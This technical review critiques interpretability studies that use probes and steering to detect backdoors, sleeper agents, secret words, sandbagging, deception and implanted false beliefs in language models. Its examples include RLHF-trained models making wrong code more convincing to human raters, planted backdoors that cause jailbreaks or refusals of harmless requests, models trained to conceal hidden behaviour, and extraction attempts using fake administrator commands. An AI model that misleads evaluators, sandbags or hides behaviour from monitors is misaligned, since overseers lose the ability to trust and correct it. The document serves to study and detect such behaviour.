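*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on a model without a planted backdoor. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with an automatic substitute for the human ratings. In the programming experiment, the model earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Training barely increased the share of correct programs, but it made wrong ones more convincing. Human evaluators, who had ten minutes per program, accepted 47.9% of the incorrect programs after training, up from 29.6% before.

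Wen and colleagues used the same kind of yes/no contrast pair as Anthropic but replaced the difference of means with a small neural network. They searched over layers, forms of regularisation and learning-rate schedules, and reported the best AUROC. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but did little better than chance at detecting wrong outputs from the RLHF model. Reporting the best result from a search tends to inflate the score, which makes the failure on the RLHF model more convincing.

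Anthropic's probe predicted from the prompt whether a trigger would cause the model to defect, while this one had to detect wrong responses. The sleeper agent had to distinguish the two years to learn its behaviour, but the RLHF model could earn its reward without tracking whether a program was correct, and a probe can't find a distinction that the model doesn't make. The result therefore shows that success on sleeper agents doesn't carry over to misleading outputs in general, but it doesn't show that the RLHF model had knowledge of its errors that the probe missed.

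Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, cite this failure as a sign that sleeper agents may be too simple as model organisms. They trained a logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they had not fine-tuned to deceive. The training data were pairs in which the user told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, followed by the same true fact. The probe separated deceptive from honest responses in more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999. A generic contrast can thus work without a planted backdoor. But the probe also scored honest responses in these scenarios much higher than ordinary chat, which suggests that it partly detects whether a situation relates to deception.

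### The probe on other backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested a version of the defection probe on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train six backdoors into each:

- answering harmful requests (the jailbreak backdoor)
- giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country
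- refusing harmless requests
- refusing to follow instructions unless the prompt contains a password
- replying with a fixed phrase about watching the user
- misjudging the sentiment of a text

A seventh backdoor, on Qwen3-8B only, also changed sentiment judgements, but the researchers inserted it by editing the weights directly.

The researchers fitted the probe to yes/no questions such as "Are you waiting for a trigger?". They report using 50 questions, but their list has 25 with two answers each, so 50 may be the number of question-answer pairs. They tested each backdoor on 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. They do not say which layer the probe used, so their results are hard to compare with Anthropic's.

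They report two sets of AUROCs. Judging by the results for individual backdoors, the first set comes from fitting a separate probe on each backdoored model, and the second from fitting one probe on the jailbreak model and applying it unchanged to the other five. The last column below shows the first set recalculated, with each result counted in whichever direction gives the higher AUROC.

| Model | Fitted on each model | Carried over from the jailbreak model | Fitted on each model, better direction |
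|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The recalculation matters because some individual AUROCs are far below chance, such as 0.16 for the country backdoor on Gemma-3-12B and 0.11 for the password backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B. These probes separate the prompts well but rank them backwards. The formula in the paper subtracts the activations for the dangerous answers from those for the safe ones, which is the reverse of Anthropic's. Mahmoud and colleagues do not say whether they flipped the scores afterwards. A low value could be correct for the password backdoor, because its trigger restores normal behaviour.

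The probe remains far below 99% however the signs are counted. The last column also overstates the probe's performance, since choosing the better direction requires knowing which prompts contain the trigger. The probe did best on the jailbreak backdoor, with an average AUROC of 0.74 over the six models. The average for the sentiment backdoor was 0.44, perhaps because misjudging a film review has little to do with questions about danger and deception.

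These results fit Anthropic's warning that how prominent the signal is may depend on how the backdoor was trained. Mahmoud and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters for one pass through the data, which may have left a smaller gap between prompts with and without the trigger. But they did not measure the gap, and their models, triggers and possibly layer also differed from Anthropic's.

### Steering along the probe direction

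Mahmoud and colleagues also steered the Qwen3-8B models with the probe direction. They subtracted it on prompts containing the trigger to see how far the backdoor's success rate fell, and added it on clean prompts to see how often the backdoor behaviour appeared. They used a direction from a single backdoored model for all the backdoors.

| Backdoor | Reduction with the trigger | Behaviour induced without the trigger |
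|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44% | 41% |
| Unsafe advice by country | 38% | 99% |
| Fixed phrase | 15% | 51% |
| Refusal | 4% | 46% |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 4% | 100% |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 1% | 100% |

Inducing the behaviour shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the trigger works through it. Any harmful response counts as a success for the country backdoor, so a general push towards harmful advice would be enough. A sentiment backdoor succeeds when the model gives the attacker's label, so a push that made the model give that label every time would also succeed. The 51% for the fixed phrase is more informative, because a general push towards bad behaviour would be unlikely to produce one particular sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues report no results for random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect any sufficiently strong push would have produced.

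The weak suppression suggests that the backdoors mostly do not depend on this direction. A model can reach the same behaviour in several ways. Steering can induce the behaviour through any of them, but to suppress it, steering must block the one the trigger uses. Poorly chosen steering strengths could also explain some of the failures, but other directions worked better in the same study. The difference of means between prompts with and without the trigger, also taken from a single backdoor, reduced refusals by 77%, compared with 4% for the probe direction, and a single sparse feature eliminated them. Steering can therefore suppress the refusal backdoor, but the defection probe finds the wrong direction for it.

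A researcher who knows the trigger can look for the backdoor's direction directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) took the difference between mean activations on responses to prompts with and without the trigger, then edited the weights of layers 12 to 34 so that they no longer wrote along that direction. Attacks that inserted malicious code then succeeded 0% of the time. Erasing a direction that only partly overlaps with the backdoor's would do much less. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, 91% of the signal would remain (1 − 0.3²).

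Even a correctly identified backdoor direction may affect other behaviour. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it alone made the model more harmful. Their full method therefore preserves four refusal-related directions.

A direction may detect a trigger perfectly without influencing the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after certain Latin phrases. They looked for sparse features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary text or normal translation requests. Many features in the attention and MLP outputs detected the trigger reliably, but removing them rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it.

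Some features in the residual stream controlled the behaviour. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, activating a French feature made the model continue in French on up to 95% of prompts without the trigger. In the same setting, the best German feature detected its trigger as well as the best French feature did, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed triggers and false alarms) of 0.946 for both. But activating German features produced German on at most 7% of prompts, and removing them reduced the rate of switching to German by at most two percentage points. Antoun and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little German in training for steering to work well.

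## Secret-word models: near-perfect accuracy that may identify the checkpoint

Unlike a backdoor, a secret word has the same value on every prompt, so probing for it requires comparing different checkpoints. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) compares 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Its probes predicted the secret word with more than 98% accuracy under every condition. However, the data split allows a probe to reach this score by recognising each copy, regardless of its secret word.

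### Twenty checkpoints and five words

The models play a version of Taboo, a game in which a player gives clues to a word without saying it. The secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book", and each had four LoRA adapters. Cooperative models were trained on conversations in which the model gives helpful clues, and strict models were trained on the same conversations plus examples of refusing to reveal the word. Each kind had a pure version, trained only on game data, and a mixed version, trained on data that was half ordinary chat.

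Bersia and Gaintseva collected activations under five conditions, with 100 prompts each:

- requests for a clue
- attempts to trick the model into revealing the word, such as a fake administrator command
- instructions to think about the word without saying it
- a request for a clue followed by a fixed neutral reply, such as "Okay, got it", which was the same for all models
- unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?"

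For each prompt, they averaged the residual stream over the response tokens at layers 9, 18 and 27 of the 36-layer model. They added the unmodified base model as a sixth class, bringing the total to about 2,100 vectors per probe. They standardised the entries and fitted a logistic regression with C = 1, a weak penalty for this number of examples. The probe has one weight vector for each class and chooses the class with the highest score.

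| Condition | Layer 9 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Extraction attempt | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Thinking about the word | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Fixed reply | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated question | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.3% |

Chance accuracy is 16.7% for six classes. A probe that always guesses the same word would score 19%, because the base model supplies only 100 of the examples. The last row is surprising because a model doesn't need its secret word to multiply 15 by 27, yet the probe could identify that word from the activations on the answer.

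### How a probe can succeed by recognising checkpoints

The scores come from stratified five-fold cross-validation, which balanced the classes but did not keep each checkpoint's activations together. On average, 80 of a checkpoint's 100 activations were in the training data and 20 in the test data. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the accuracy may therefore reflect checkpoint signatures and does not establish that a probe could find the word in a new checkpoint.

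To see how this could happen, suppose that fine-tuned copy k adds its own constant vector s_k to every activation:

h = g + s_k

Here g depends only on the prompt. Twenty such vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always separable under any labelling, just as 100 prompts are. The probe could put the four "moon" vectors in one class even if they had nothing in common. It would do equally well if the researcher had assigned the five words to the 20 checkpoints at random. The test activations contain the same 20 vectors as the training activations, so cross-validation would not expose the problem.

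In the other conditions, models with different secret words may write different responses, and the probe could detect the vocabulary of those responses. The fixed replies rule this out because every model processes the same text, so any differences in their activations must come from the adapters. But any two adapters trained on different data will produce some difference, so the probe could still score perfectly on fixed replies by recognising the checkpoint rather than the secret word.

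### A split that holds out whole checkpoints

Four checkpoints per word make a grouped split easy to build. The researcher drops the base model, which has only one checkpoint, and uses four folds. Each fold holds out one version of the model for each of the five words, such as the strict mixed models. The probe trains on 1,500 activations from 15 checkpoints and is tested on 500 from the other five, with a chance accuracy of 20%. If the researcher also tunes the penalty or the layer, the inner folds also have to keep each checkpoint's activations together.

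The results should then be analysed as 20 checkpoints, not 2,000 activations. If the word leaves no common trace, the signature of a new checkpoint points in an arbitrary direction, and the probe may assign nearly all of its 100 activations to the same word, making them almost all right or almost all wrong. By chance, the probe would get about 4 of the 20 checkpoints right, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8 checkpoints, or 9 percentage points. Treating the activations as independent would give a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. The probe would have to classify about eight checkpoints correctly before chance became an unlikely explanation, since the probability of getting eight or more right by chance is roughly 3%.

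A researcher can also test for signatures without changing the folds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a suitable control from another setting. Its probes read activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning and predicted whether patching in each activation would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. The "origin control" gives all activations from one position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by identifying the position.

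The equivalent test for the secret words is to assign the words to the checkpoints at random, four checkpoints per word, and refit the probe with the original folds. If accuracy stays near 99%, the original 99% is not evidence that the probe detects the words.

The same study shuffled the real labels among activations at each position. Its real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected something besides position. This control would not work for a secret word, because all activations from a checkpoint have the same label and shuffling labels within a checkpoint changes nothing. It would work for a backdoor, because the labels vary within each checkpoint.

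### Which transfer tests use new checkpoints

Bersia and Gaintseva did run some tests on checkpoints that a probe had not seen. They trained five-way probes on one version of the models under one condition, such as strict mixed models asked for a clue, and tested them on every other combination. They did this at layers 4, 8, 18 and 33. With four versions and four conditions (they left out the unrelated questions), there are 16 combinations and 256 pairs of training and test sets per layer:

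| Test set compared with training set | Pairs | New checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, same condition | 16 | No |
| Same version, different condition | 48 | No |
| Different version, any condition | 192 | Yes |

The probe is tested on new checkpoints only when the version changes, because each version has one checkpoint per word. Changing the condition gives the same five checkpoints different prompts. Bersia and Gaintseva describe the transfer between combinations as strong, but this description covers both the 48 pairs with familiar checkpoints and the 192 with new ones.

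Even so, the larger group would dominate any average. If the 48 pairs scored 100% and the 192 pairs scored 20%, the average would be only 36%. An average of 80% would require at least 75% on the new checkpoints. If transfer is this strong, signatures unique to single checkpoints cannot explain it, and the four checkpoints for each word must share something.

All four models learned from the same clue conversations, so they may share more than the word. Any quirk of the "moon" conversations, such as longer replies or a favourite phrase, could leave the same trace in each. Every model also used the same random seed, so all the adapters started from the same random weights. The shared starting point can't distinguish one word from another, but it may make two adapters trained on overlapping data more alike.

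A stronger test would use new "moon" checkpoints with other seeds and clues written by another model. It could also include a model trained to discuss the moon openly. If the probe labels that model "moon" too, the probe is detecting the topic of the training data rather than a hidden word.

### Reading the word through the model's own vocabulary

A vocabulary readout, also known as a logit lens, looks for the word without training a probe. At the end of a language model, a matrix called the LM head converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The readout applies this matrix to an earlier layer. Bersia and Gaintseva applied it to the difference between fine-tuned and base activations at layer 18, averaged over matched prompts:

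δ = mean h(fine-tuned) − mean h(base)

They then ranked the secret word among all 151,936 tokens. When they shuffled the words between models, the median rank was between about 75,000 and 79,000, as expected from chance. The table gives the ranks for the cooperative models, where a low number means the readout places the word near the top.

| Word | Clue, pure | Fixed reply, pure | Unrelated question, pure | Unrelated question, mixed |
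|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaf | 6 | 138 | 734 | 34,700 |
| moon | 6 | 2,486 | 352 | 20,800 |
| wave | 4 | 1,815 | 716 | 38,900 |
| flag | 43 | 35,500 | 3,770 | 37,600 |
| book | 965 | 97,700 | 47,100 | 38,500 |

This readout has no weights fitted to the checkpoints, so it can't learn their signatures. A rank of 6 for "moon" must reflect something related to the moon. When the prompt asks for a clue, the rank could partly reflect the text of the clue. The fixed replies rule this out, and "leaf", "moon" and "wave" still rank in the top 2% of the vocabulary.

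A word can still rank low in the readout when a probe decodes it perfectly, because the readout scores each word along only one direction. Suppose activations have three entries and the LM head scores "moon" by the first entry alone. Fine-tuning on "moon" shifts the activations by (−0.1, 2, 0), and fine-tuning on "leaf" shifts them by (−0.1, 0, 2). Both shifts change the readout's score for "moon" by −0.1, but a probe that subtracts the third entry from the second gets 2 for one and −2 for the other, so it can separate the two models. The second and third entries might hold the word in a form that later layers convert into a token, or ideas associated with the word, or only a checkpoint signature.

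An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, provides evidence that the word "book" is present in another form. This oracle had trained only on activations from the base model, so it could not have learned the signatures of the fine-tuned copies. On fixed replies from the pure cooperative models, it named "book" in 96% of 25 scored outputs, although the readout ranked that word 97,700th. It named the other four words in 40% to 76% of outputs. The oracle did not answer "book" by default, because it gave that answer in at most 9% of outputs for the pure strict "book" model on the same replies.

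On unrelated questions, the oracle never named the secret word of any model, and for most of the mixed models the word ranked in the tens of thousands in the readout. Yet the probe at layer 18 made about 17 mistakes on 2,100 activations, so it classified at least 98% of the activations from mixed models correctly. Similarly, on extraction attempts with the strict models, the oracle almost never named the word, while the probe was 99.9% accurate. An oracle can miss information that is present, but a natural explanation for these results is that the probe detects a checkpoint signature.

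The same doubt applies to part of the paper's main argument. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a fine-tuned model's activations became worse at naming that model's word. They argue that the word is still present inside these oracles, partly because linear probes can decode it there. Those probes also used folds that mixed activations from the same checkpoints. Removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the right word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, which is separate evidence that the training blocks an answer the oracle could otherwise give.

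### Why unrelated text carries traces of the training

The effect named in the title of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) would explain a signal on arithmetic questions. A LoRA adapter adds its correction BAx at every token, including those in an arithmetic problem. If all the training data is about one game, the loss doesn't penalise the adapter for shifting activations on other subjects, as long as the shift helps with the game.

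The measurements of δ fit this account. On unrelated questions, the pure cooperative models ranked four of the five words between 352nd and 3,770th, far better than chance. Mixing in ordinary chat, which penalises changes that make normal answers worse, pushed these words down to between 20,800th and 38,900th.

The overall shift was larger in the mixed models, however. The length of δ on unrelated questions was between 17 and 18 for these models and between 9 and 11 for the pure cooperative ones. Some of that shift may be a change in answering style that all the mixed models share, which would not help a probe distinguish the words. But a checkpoint's activations can differ a great deal from the base model's without pointing towards the word, and a small checkpoint-specific part of that difference would be enough for the probe.

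### Labels that coincide with the source or the wording of the data

A label can coincide with many properties besides the identity of the checkpoint. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the label coincides with the source of the question. They gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to Qwen3-14B, and labelled the benchmarks as deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abductive reasoning looks for the best explanation of some observations). A logistic-regression probe at layer 32 of 40 predicted the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

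All the deductive questions came from one benchmark, so a probe that detects deductive questions also detects that benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a ridge regression that predicted each activation from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance was 33.3%. They concluded that the original probe had detected only the format.

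This control would almost certainly have given the same result even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. Predicting activations from the source amounts to predicting the mean of each class, and subtracting that prediction makes the class means nearly equal, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work regress out only the number of options and the response length. Their experiment shows that this dataset can't be used to distinguish a representation of reasoning from a representation of format, but it doesn't show which one the probe found.

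Another of their controls seems to have failed. They report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of answer options. One benchmark, with a third of the questions, has two options and the others have four, so the classifier should have got all of that third right and half of the rest, for 67% accuracy. Their steering test had little power to detect an effect because it used at most 15 questions. Five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the direction between reasoning types (p = 0.286).

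Regressing out the source would fail for the secret words too. Subtracting each checkpoint's mean activation removes its signature, but also any constant trace of the word. The researcher needs data in which the label and the confound vary independently, such as new checkpoints for a secret word or a single benchmark with several types of reasoning.

The text can also reveal the label. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, an ICML 2026 study, tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. In many such experiments, the system prompt specifies the behaviour, or the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Removing the tokens that contained this evidence reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

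The researchers also trained model organisms that showed the behaviour without putting it into words. For bias, probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 on these organisms, compared with 0.74 in unfiltered evaluations. For sandbagging, they reached 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. Both the model and the text differ in this comparison, so the change in text may not explain the whole drop. The filtering experiments are more direct evidence that the probes depended on the text.

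### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe merely memorises its inputs. They used probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a fixed label at random, so that "dog" might always be an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

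selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe classifies words as nouns or verbs, and 90 of the 100 test words also appear in its training data. On the control task, a probe that memorises perfectly gets those 90 right and should guess about half of the other 10 correctly, for an accuracy of about 95%. If it scores 97% on the real task, its selectivity is about 2 points, and memorisation could explain nearly all of its success. A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 37 points, and it memorises too poorly for memorisation to be the main explanation.

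Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its selectivity (real-task accuracy minus control accuracy) was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe.

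Selectivity can also change how a researcher ranks layers. The linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The higher accuracy on the first layer may come from information about which word is present, which makes memorising easier.

Later researchers questioned whether the control task measures what it should. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to the control is pure memorisation, because a word like *love*, which can be a noun or a verb in real text, gets the same label everywhere. This makes the control very unlike a task about language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a good control score must come from the probe. A method that gets its labels by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on a control task, only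 19.8 points less than on the real one, although other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective. The activations already contain the word's identity, which is all the control task requires.

For the secret-word probes, selectivity depends on how the researcher assigns the random labels. If each activation gets its own label, a probe that uses only checkpoint signatures scores about 20% on the control and 99% on the real task, so its selectivity is 79 points. Barez and colleagues state that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property, but here it would come entirely from the signatures.

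A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's method would give each prompt a random label, as they did for each word. This tests whether the probe can memorise prompts, not whether it recognises checkpoints. Revealing the checkpoint's signature requires assigning labels to whole checkpoints, as in the origin control. The same probe would then score about 99% on both the secret-word task and the control task, so its selectivity would be zero.

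### Why flexible probes give weaker evidence

The difference between ELMo's linear and neural-network probes illustrates an argument for simple probes. A probe's success is strong evidence that the model represents a concept only if the probe would probably have failed otherwise. Suppose a linear probe succeeds 90% of the time when the model represents the concept and 10% of the time when it does not. Starting from even odds, a success raises the probability that the model represents the concept to 90%. If a more flexible probe succeeds 95% and 70% of the time, a success raises the probability only to 58%, because the probe can often compute the answer from other information.

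Experiments with a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello show how this happens. Researchers recovered the board from its activations with neural-network probes that classified each square as empty, black or white, but linear probes failed. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes succeed if the classes are empty, the current player's piece and the opponent's piece. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, which a small neural network can compute but a linear probe cannot. The neural-network probes could have computed colour themselves, so their success did not show that the model represented the pieces by colour.

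A linear probe avoids that mistake but can still rely on the wrong feature. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, found that the activations at one word contain a lot of information about neighbouring words. They suggest that probes could learn standard grammatical tasks from this information, even if the model represents no grammar. In their view, limiting a probe's flexibility helps to estimate how hard a task is to learn but can't show what the activations represent. Nor would it do so for the secret-word models, since even a difference-of-means probe could be detecting a checkpoint signature instead of the secret word.

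## Implanted false beliefs: applying a base-model probe after fine-tuning

To find out whether a model believes a falsehood that fine-tuning has implanted, a researcher can train a truth probe on unrelated statements and then apply it to the falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this as part of a wider study of how deeply models hold implanted beliefs. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims were of four kinds:

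- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete sealing its own cracks by absorbing methane
- invented events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, such as Kansas voters approving an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 (they rejected it)
- invented events from after the cutoff, such as the failure of the 2024 uprising against the Assad regime in Syria

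The researchers trained the logistic-regression probe on last-token activations from layer 35, using 200 true and false answers to questions about the category of a person or thing, such as whether a name belongs to a company or an artist. They then ran the model on both answers to two-option questions about each implanted claim. They counted the implant as a success if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

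Most claims passed this test, and the egregious ones did worst. The model trained on the gravity claim was also inconsistent. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

Models given a persuasive system prompt, with no fine-tuning, also passed the probe test for most claims. But they often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, while fine-tuned models usually defended it. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that a model will keep a belief when challenged. Probe scores did reflect some of this difference when Slocum and colleagues told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, as the prompted models' scores then fell further than those of the fine-tuned models.

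### A probe trained to find the implants

Slocum and colleagues also asked whether any linear probe could tell the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and added 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 claims, with the implanted falsehoods labelled false, and tested them on the remaining one. They included the true implants so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising claims from synthetic documents.

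These probes caught all the egregious and subtle falsehoods but missed every event from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The misses on later events are unsurprising because the model had no information that contradicted them. The three misses on earlier events are better evidence of a convincing implant. When the researchers left out the true implants, the probes caught more of the earlier events, so the synthetic documents leave a detectable trace.

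A probe can pick out a claim for reasons other than the model disbelieving it. Slocum and colleagues decomposed one such probe into sparse features and found that some respond to false statements, but others to hypothetical scenarios and to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

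### A probe fitted before the fine-tuning

Slocum's truth probes were fitted on the fine-tuned models, so they could adapt to any change that fine-tuning made to the activations. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) instead used probes fitted on the base model. They wanted to measure whether training on synthetic documents, which often describe invented companies and products as real, makes a model believe in other things that don't exist.

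The researchers' documents described a fictional AI system, PRISM-4, and its fictional maker, Nexus Research. From each chat model, they trained four model organisms, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as promoting itself, using two methods. In direct fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA adapter on the chat model. In grafting, they trained the adapter on the pre-trained model, which had no chat training, and then added the learned weight changes to the chat model.

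Nutter and colleagues trained the truth probe on the unmodified chat model's activations for 1,600 statements, 400 from each of four datasets: Spanish–English translations, comparisons of numbers, facts about cities, and general-knowledge claims. At every layer at least 40% of the way through the network, they took the activation at the last token, standardised its entries and fitted a logistic regression with C = 0.01. They kept the layers whose probes had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the training data.

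This rule appears to have removed no layers. Qwen3-14B has 41 sets of activations, counting the embeddings, and 25 of them are at least 40% of the way through the model. The researchers kept 25. The counts also match for the three other models they validated. Overfitting makes a high training AUROC easy to reach, so the rule could hardly have separated good layers from bad ones.

In the more demanding held-out test, the researchers trained the probe on three of the four datasets and tested it on the other, using each dataset as the test set once. A probe that had learned something specific to statements about cities would fail on translations. The average AUROC over the kept layers was 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and 0.966 for Llama-3.3-70B. The lowest score on any held-out dataset was 0.615 for Qwen and 0.846 for Llama, so a layer rule based on these scores would have had low-scoring layers to remove.

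### Real, fictional and made-up entities

Nutter and colleagues applied the probe to statements about 50 real entities, such as Marie Curie, 49 well-known fictional ones, such as Sherlock Holmes, and 47 that they had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. Each entity appeared in four statements:

- "E exists in the real world."
- "E is fictional."
- "E exists in reality, in fiction, or in legend."
- "E is nonexistent both in reality and in fiction."

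They took the probe's probability that each statement was true, subtracted it from 1 for the second and fourth statements, and averaged the results. A perfect truth probe would give real entities 100% and made-up ones 0%. It would give fictional ones 50%, because characters such as Sherlock Holmes do exist in fiction.

On the unmodified Qwen3-14B, real entities averaged 76%, fictional ones 52% and made-up ones 45%. Even before fine-tuning, therefore, the probe was poor at detecting that made-up entities don't exist. Testing on held-out datasets could not reveal this weakness, because none of the four datasets was about existence.

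The gap between real and made-up entities was 30.0 points before fine-tuning, 9.7 after direct fine-tuning and 18.6 after grafting. The AUROC for separating real entities from the other two groups was 0.84, 0.65 and 0.75 respectively. By both measures, direct fine-tuning appears to have made real and unreal entities harder to separate than grafting did.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the gap again shrank, from 28.6 points to 11.1 with direct fine-tuning and 20.7 with grafting, but the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.82 and 0.83 respectively. The probe still ranked real entities above unreal ones almost as reliably as before, although its probabilities had moved closer together.

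### Changed beliefs or moved activations

A smaller gap can mean that the model now represents made-up entities as more real. It can also mean that fine-tuning moved the activations relative to a fixed probe (probe drift).

Fine-tuning can move a model's activations without harming a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on 800,000 examples selected with the help of a reasoning model. The difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUROC was only −0.011 to +0.027. Movement perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w doesn't affect its scores, so researchers have to measure drift with the probe itself,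 on statements whose truth the fine-tuning should not have affected.

Nutter and colleagues applied the fixed probe to unrelated factual statements in every fine-tuned model and concluded that it had retained its accuracy. On Qwen, direct fine-tuning lowered the AUROC for plain statements from 1.000 to about 0.98, and the drop was larger when the statements appeared in a chat without a system prompt. The 1.000 matches the AUROC on the probe's training data, which suggests that the check reused the training statements.

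The table compares the drop in this chat format with the drop for entities. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, each AUROC corresponds to a distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations. The "lost" columns give the share of that distance that disappeared.

| Fine-tuned model | AUROC, unrelated statements | Lost | AUROC, entities | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct | 0.978 → 0.899 | 37% | 0.844 → 0.649 | 62% |
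| Qwen, grafted | 0.978 → 0.949 | 19% | 0.844 → 0.753 | 32% |
| Llama, direct | 0.982 → 0.939 | 26% | 0.843 → 0.819 | 9% |
| Llama, grafted | 0.982 → 0.979 | 3% | 0.843 → 0.829 | 6% |

On Qwen, the probe lost more of its ability to separate entities than to separate unrelated true and false statements, so drift may explain part of the decline but probably not all. On Llama with direct fine-tuning, the loss was larger for the unrelated statements, and drift alone could explain the small change in the entity AUROC. These comparisons are rough because they average over many layers and the prompt format clearly matters.

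### How a uniform shift can shrink the gap

The drift check is also limited by its reliance on AUROC, which a uniform shift in the scores does not change. Such a shift can greatly shrink the gap between real and made-up entities, because that gap is a difference in probabilities.

Suppose the probe gives a real entity a score of 2 on "E exists in the real world" and −2 on "E is fictional", and gives a made-up entity the opposite scores. If we convert the scores to probabilities, subtract the second probability from 1 and average the two results, the real entity gets 88% and the made-up one 12%, a gap of 76 points. Now suppose fine-tuning adds 4 to every score. The real entity's scores become 6 and 2, which average 56% by the same method, and the made-up entity's become 2 and 6, which average 44%. The gap falls to 12 points, although the probe still ranks the two entities correctly on each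 statement.

If the researcher pools both statements after the flip, the AUROC in this example also falls from 1 to 0.75, but it stays at 1 if the researcher computes it separately for each statement. Nutter and colleagues calculated their entity AUROCs on flipped probabilities, so a shift of this kind could have lowered those too.

Some of the organisms went through a second round of fine-tuning, on conversations in which the model conceals its hidden behaviour. In one case, on Qwen, the fixed probe then separated real from unreal entities better than it had in the unmodified model, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84. Training a model to conceal its behaviour seems unlikely to improve its knowledge of what exists, so the fine-tuning had probably shifted the activations in a way that happened to make the entities easier for the probe to separate.

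### Disagreement with fill-in-the-blank questions

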